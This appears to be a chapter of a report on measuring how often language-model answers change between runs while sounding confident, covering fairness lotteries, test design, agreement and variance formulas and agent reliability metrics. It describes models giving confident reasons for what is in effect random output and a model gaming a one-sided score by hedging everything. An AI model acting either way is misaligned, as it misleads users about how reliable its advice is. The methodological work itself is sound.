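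Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for lotteries when there are more deserving people than places. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why fairness requires that someone get a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either by a fixed rule ignores the other's claim, while a lottery gives both a chance. Broome adds that a person with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance, so he recommends weighting the lottery by the strength of the claims. If three people have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances of getting a single place are 45%, 30% and 25%.

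Jain and colleagues also argue that a fixed ranking overstates how certain its predictions are. It always places an applicant above one with a slightly lower score, even when the data can't reliably distinguish the two.

The case for lotteries is stronger when many organizations use the same system. Jain and colleagues build on work by Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman about people whom every decision-maker rejects. On this view, an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. If one employer foolishly prefers applicants with purple shoelaces, the applicants it rejects can go elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same software, those applicants are shut out of a whole field of work. That exclusion is the moral problem, and a sensible rule can cause it as well as an arbitrary one.

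Suppose five employers each interview 20% of the same applicants. If all five use the same fixed ranking, 80% of the applicants get no interview. If each holds a separate lottery with equal chances, 33% get no interview (0.8⁵). A weighted lottery would fall in between.

Run-to-run variance lacks most of what makes such a lottery fair, though it can look like one. Nobody has set the odds to match the strength of people's claims. The applicants don't know that chance played a part, and the model may give each of them a confident reason for the result. The variance may not spread the opportunities much either. In a typical run of GPT-6.1 Sol, about 82% of the usual top five kept their places, so most of the other applicants would be rejected each time.

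Many decisions also don't involve a scarce resource. If a bank wrongly charged two customers the same fee, it can refund both, so a lottery between them would serve no purpose. Priest therefore recommends that auditors report differences between groups separately from instability in individual decisions. In the complaints study, average differences between groups were at most half a percentage point, much smaller than the rate at which individual decisions changed. Rewriting all the complaints in one standard style removed most of the gaps linked to education and social status in GPT-4o mini's decisions but didn't make individual decisions more stable.

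Cooper and colleagues offer a third option, making no prediction when the models disagree too much. On a standard set of census data about incomes, the average error rate was 17%. It fell to 8% on the cases their method predicted, and would have been close to 40% on those it declined to predict. Somebody else has to decide the cases it declines. At the threshold the researchers used, the method would have declined almost half of the cases in the COMPAS data.

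An open lottery weighted by people's claims is therefore a fairer way to allocate a scarce good than one arbitrary rule that every organization applies. But both are poor substitutes for looking at the evidence again when the question has a right answer, such as whether a bank owes a refund. A language model whose verdict is random but argued with conviction is unpredictable like a lottery, but it doesn't disclose the randomness.

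## Measuring instability and conviction together

A tester has to measure stability and tone on the same questions to find out whether a model gives firmly worded answers that change when the question is asked again. Suppose a company wants to know how much to trust a model's purchasing advice. It picks 30 questions, writes four wordings of each and runs every wording five times, which gives 600 answers.

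### A test in five steps

1. Choose questions that people in the company really ask, and fix everything the model will read.
2. Write several wordings of each question and check that they ask the same thing.
3. Run every wording several times, each time in a fresh conversation.
4. Score how often the answers agree and, separately, how sure each one sounds.
5. Report both scores for each question.

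Using real questions matters because Busch-Geertsema and colleagues got steadier answers to questions they wrote themselves than to real ones. Each question should ask for one choice by a stated criterion, such as "Which supplier has the lowest total cost?", so that two different answers conflict.

Two people who don't know the purpose of the test can check whether a careful adviser might answer any of the wordings differently. The company drops a wording if either says yes. Romanou and colleagues had a model check 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three expert annotators labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest kinds.

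The company should run the 600 prompts in random order, so that a news story or a change to the service doesn't affect only one wording. It should also count failed runs instead of repeating them until they work. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), 70 of 627 planned outputs were missing. A model that failed on a prompt once was more likely to fail on it again, so the remaining data slightly favoured models that completed their tasks.

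To score agreement, a grader sorts the answers to a question into groups that make the same recommendation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which tests models that turn written requirements into logical formulas, uses the share of pairs of runs that agree. With $n$ runs, of which $n_k$ fall into group $k$, this share is

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

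If eight of ten runs recommend supplier A and two recommend B, the agreement is (56 + 2)/90, or 0.64. A user who asked twice would get the same supplier about 64% of the time. If different recommendations count as contradictions, this figure is also the average intrinsic confidence of the ten answers.

A separate grader rates how decisive each answer is without seeing the other runs, because knowing that they conflict could influence the rating. People should also rate a sample of the answers, since judge models match human ratings less well on long texts.

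The company can then list the questions on which the model was both firm and unstable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a similar combination separately, although it measures internal confidence from token scores instead of reruns. It suggests flagging such answers, withholding them or sampling more. It also recommends reporting whether linguistic and internal confidence rise and fall together, how close they are in size, and whether the model is calibrated. If a model's decisiveness is 0.95 where agreement is 0.7 and 0.90 where agreement is 0.5, it is correctly less decisive where agreement is lower, but it is too decisive in both cases.

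### How many runs a test needs

A few matching answers are weak evidence of stability. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them in 80% of runs. Five runs will all agree with probability 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%.

| True share of the leading answer | 3 runs all agree | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 9% | 1% | Almost never |
| 80% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
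| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Someone making one important decision therefore needs to run the same question many times. It takes 29 unanimous runs to show, with 95% confidence, that the model would give that answer at least 90% of the time.

If a company wants a model's overall average score, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then more problems instead of more runs. On its coding benchmark, repeated runs could reduce the uncertainty in that average by at most 23%. Blackwell and colleagues found that, for 2024 models with a fixed seed and temperature zero, three repeats were usually enough to estimate a benchmark's average. But the average can stay steady while the answers to individual questions change.

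The 600 answers include 20 for each question, so they are not independent observations. To calculate a margin of error, the company should resample whole questions. In the coding study, treating every run as independent made the estimated uncertainty too large or too small by about a factor of two.

Agreement rates need margins of error as well. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether simulated investment returns were predictable. On 20 samples with no real predictability, all three runs reached the same verdict 17 times with the model Sol and 14 times with the model Terra. The 95% intervals are roughly 64% to 95% and 48% to 85%, so these samples don't show which model is steadier.

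Some methods for choosing the number of runs make small samples look sufficient. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* audits its own rule, which was to find the point after which the running average stayed close to the average of all the runs. The two averages are equal at the last run, so the rule always passed. This accounted for 48 of 98 cases.

Schulte and colleagues compared smaller samples from ten runs with the average of the same ten, which causes a milder version of the problem. If a brand really appears in half of all answers, its measured frequency after five runs will typically be off by 22 percentage points. But it will typically differ by only 16 points from a ten-run average that includes those five runs.

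### Wording effects that come from chance

With few runs per wording, chance differences between the runs look like effects of the wording. Suppose the company runs four wordings of one question five times each, and the model recommends supplier A in two, three, four and five runs, or 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. If wording had no effect and the model chose A in 14 of the 20 runs, the shares would still be at least this spread out 38% of the time.

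*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the formula behind this for repeated answers to different prompts, and it applies equally to wordings. If $p_w$ is the true share of runs that choose A under wording $w$, and $\bar{h}_w$ is the share observed in $K$ runs, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{h}_w) = \mathrm{Var}(p_w) + \frac{1}{K}E[p_w(1-p_w)]$$

The first term on the right is the real effect of wording. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. With one run per wording, all of the noise counts as a wording effect.

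A tester can estimate the noise and subtract it. The variance of the four observed shares is 0.067 (dividing by three, one less than the number of wordings). The noise variance for each wording is about $\bar{h}_w(1-\bar{h}_w)/(K-1)$, which gives 0.06, 0.06, 0.04 and 0, or 0.04 on average. Subtracting this average leaves 0.027 for the real effect, so about 60% of the apparent effect was noise. The corrected figure is still rough because there are only four wordings.

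Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, avoided this problem by running ten prompts, all requesting uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times each on 12 models. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 11% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 34% of the variance in their number. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% and 4%. Some prompts deliberately asked for more creative ideas, so the 36% is not a measure of prompt sensitivity.

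Testing whether a particular detail changes a model's advice requires comparing its effect with that of an ordinary paraphrase, as well as with the variation from rerunning the same prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) studied medical cases rewritten, for example, in a more uncertain tone, and sampled ten answers to each prompt. Fourteen effects were larger than the variation between reruns, but 12 of them were no larger than the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. Comparing only with reruns would have made the models look sensitive to tone when they were mostly sensitive to any rewording.

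### A score for excess conviction

The faithfulness score of Yona, Aharoni and Geva takes the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence in either direction. For confident instability, only conviction that exceeds stability matters. With $d_i$ for the decisiveness of answer $i$ and $c_i$ for its intrinsic confidence, a one-sided version is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ d_i - c_i)$$

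This formula adapts the published measure and is not an established metric. In the invented example below, a tester takes one answer to each of four questions and reruns each question 20 times.

| Question | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Two-sided gap | One-sided gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which supplier is cheapest? | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lease or buy the van? | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
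| Which printer costs least to run? | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Renew the software licence? | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 |

The two-sided score is 0.63 and the one-sided score is 0.81. If the developer makes the model sound as sure of the last two answers as their stability justifies, the two-sided score rises to 0.81. The one-sided score doesn't change, because the firm, unstable advice about the supplier and the van remains. If the developer instead tones down the first two answers to match their stability, the two-sided score also rises to 0.81, but the one-sided score rises to 1. So only the one-sided score can be used to tell which change removes the misleading advice.

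The one-sided score is easy to exploit. A model that hedged every answer until its decisiveness was zero would have a one-sided score of 1, although its two-sided score here would be 0.25. Testers should therefore publish both scores. Both scores depend on the mix of questions unless the tester averages within levels of confidence, which requires far more than four answers.

Too few reruns lower both scores. Suppose a model's decisiveness and true intrinsic confidence are both 0.8. With five reruns, the measured confidence will sometimes be 0.6 or 0.4 by chance, and the one-sided gap will average 0.066 instead of zero. With 20 reruns, it will average 0.035. A small positive gap is therefore not evidence of a fault.

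### How the measurement can mislead

A noisy grader can make a stable model look unstable. Suppose the model gives the same recommendation every time, but the grader misreads 2% of answers at random. The grades will differ in about 4% of pairs of runs and 18% of sets of ten. Grading each saved answer twice reveals this kind of error, since any difference between the two grades must come from the grader, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the grader repeats.

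Comparing lists introduces errors in matching names. Treating two spellings of the same name as different items adds false disagreement, as in the shopping audit, while merging two different products hides real disagreement. Bagal and colleagues let each theme match at most one theme in the other answer, so that a broad theme such as "product problems" could not match several narrow ones. Testers should read a sample of matches and near-misses, and report the result under both a stricter and a looser matching rule.

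If the model searches the web, the company can run part of the test with live search and part with saved pages. It should also record the time of every run. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* could not rule out gradual changes in the service, because the provider processed the requests in an unknown order. The provider may also return cached answers, which are not independent runs.

Variance shares can change a lot depending on which data a study includes. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers to questions about 20 brands, in eight languages and from three providers. A classifier scored each answer as negative, neutral or positive. The language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance in these scores, but only 5% when Żatuchin left out English.

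| | Variance, all languages | Share | Variance, without English | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.0110 | 26.5% | 0.0007 | 5.1% |
| Brand | 0.0006 | 1.5% | 0.0003 | 2.2% |
| Provider and prompt | 0.0011 | 2.7% | 0.0002 | 1.4% |
| Everything else | 0.0288 | 69.3% | 0.0132 | 91.3% |
| Total | 0.0415 | 100% | 0.0145 | 100% |

Brand's variance fell by almost half, but its share rose because the total variance fell by 65%. Language's share stayed between 26.8% and 28.0% whichever other language was left out.

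The classifier rated 36% of English answers as negative but only 0.7% of the others. English answers may really be more critical. But English was the only one of the study's languages in the tweets used to train the classifier, so the classifier may just detect criticism better in English. The study's results fit both explanations.

The "everything else" row is also easy to misread as run-to-run noise. Żatuchin ran 12 of the 15 prompts only once for each combination of brand, language and provider, and the row includes effects such as one provider treating one brand differently. An earlier version of the study used its variance estimates to advise on how to divide a budget between repeats, prompts and providers, but Żatuchin withdrew that advice. Anyone who publishes variance shares should also give the variances, and repeat the calculation with each language or model left out in turn.

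### Measures from tests of AI agents

Researchers who test agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, already measure whether repeated runs succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of $k$ tries at a task. If it succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

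An agent that completes a refund correctly in eight of ten runs has a pass^3 of 56/120, or 0.47.

The measure mixes ability with consistency, so *SEATauBench* (2026) divides it by the average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead defines outcome consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

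Suppose agent X always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the other half, while agent Y has an even chance of completing each task.

| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass^3 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| pass^3 divided by average success | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task. With so few runs, agent Y's outcome consistency would average 0.20 instead of 0, because the results of a few runs are often more one-sided than the true rate.

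They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order.

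Calibration improved noticeably in recent models while consistency improved little, which supports measuring the two separately. The researchers asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, but compared these ratings with success, not consistency. The same data could show whether agents are most confident on tasks they complete in only some runs.

Incorrect answer keys can also make a sound agent look overconfident, because it is marked wrong for a correct answer it was sure of. Earlier work found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. On the remaining 26 tasks, calibration scores were better for almost all agents, but consistency scores were not reliably better.

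None of these measures transfers directly to open-ended judgments, which have no success rate. A tester can instead measure the chance that $k$ runs all give the same answer. For two runs, this is the share of pairs that agree. The prompt robustness measure of Rabanser and colleagues would need a similar change. It divides accuracy on paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals, so it misses changes in individual answers that leave overall accuracy the same.

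### Estimating stability from one run

Repeated runs take a lot of compute, especially for models that reason at length. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a model to read one run, including its reasoning, and predict how often other runs would give the same answer. They ran each question ten times to create the training data. After training, a prediction requires only one pass over text the original model has already written.

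For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured stability. Predictions from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were given the same runs but no special training, reached only 0.27 and 0.22. The reasoning text therefore contains signs of instability that even strong models mostly fail to detect. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the correlation was 0.57 when the predictor was given the reasoning and 0.32 when it was given only the question and answer.

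The method worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of question. On three datasets the predictor had not seen in training, the correlations were 0.24, 0.12 and almost zero. Further training on the new data raised them to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44. The predictor also starts as a copy of the model it studies, so customers of closed models can't build one this way. Levy and colleagues used mathematics, fact-checking and logic questions whose answers a program can compare, and advice may be harder to predict. If the method worked for advice, a company could screen every answer and rerun only the doubtful ones.

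*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a rerun method that uses less compute and needs no training. It cuts off the reasoning partway, generates a new ending and checks whether the same answer returns. Correct answers return more often than wrong ones. Like the continuations that Gani and colleagues sampled, this method can make a model look steadier than fresh runs would.

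### What laboratories report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a result on the stability of open-ended answers. In automated interviews, Mythos 5.1 rated how it felt about its own circumstances, and the ratings were "highly consistent across repeated interviews". Its answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training. The card's table of contents lists no separate evaluation of whether forecasts, recommendations or advice stay the same between runs.

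OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a rule like pass^k to score attempts to get harmful help from the model. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe assistance across a set number of attacks. Because the attackers adapt to the model's replies, the result measures resistance to varied pressure rather than consistency on a repeated question.
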